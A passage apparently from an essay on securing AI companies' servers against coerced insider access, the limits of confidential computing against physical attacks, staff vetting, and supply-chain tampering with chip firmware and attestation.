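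That rule won't help if the pressure comes from people with authority over the administrators. An investor can use its financial hold over a company to gain access, and RAND also lists cases in which some or all of a company's leaders knowingly cooperate. A government may be able to demand access by law. In each case the administrators would receive what looked like an ordinary instruction from their employer, and the tenant might never learn of it.

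Confidential computing is the defence best suited to this situation, because the tenant can check the machine before sending it anything valuable. But the operator also has physical access to the server, and vendors don't claim that commercial confidential computing stops sophisticated physical attacks. An AI company can avoid depending on a cloud operator by running its own servers, but its own staff then become the target. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its employees well enough to withstand a determined state, and suggest that governments may have to help.

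The tenant must also trust the companies that make the processors and GPUs. RAND lists suppliers as targets of such attacks. If someone persuaded or forced a chip maker to sign altered firmware and publish matching reference values, the attestation report would show no sign of the alteration.
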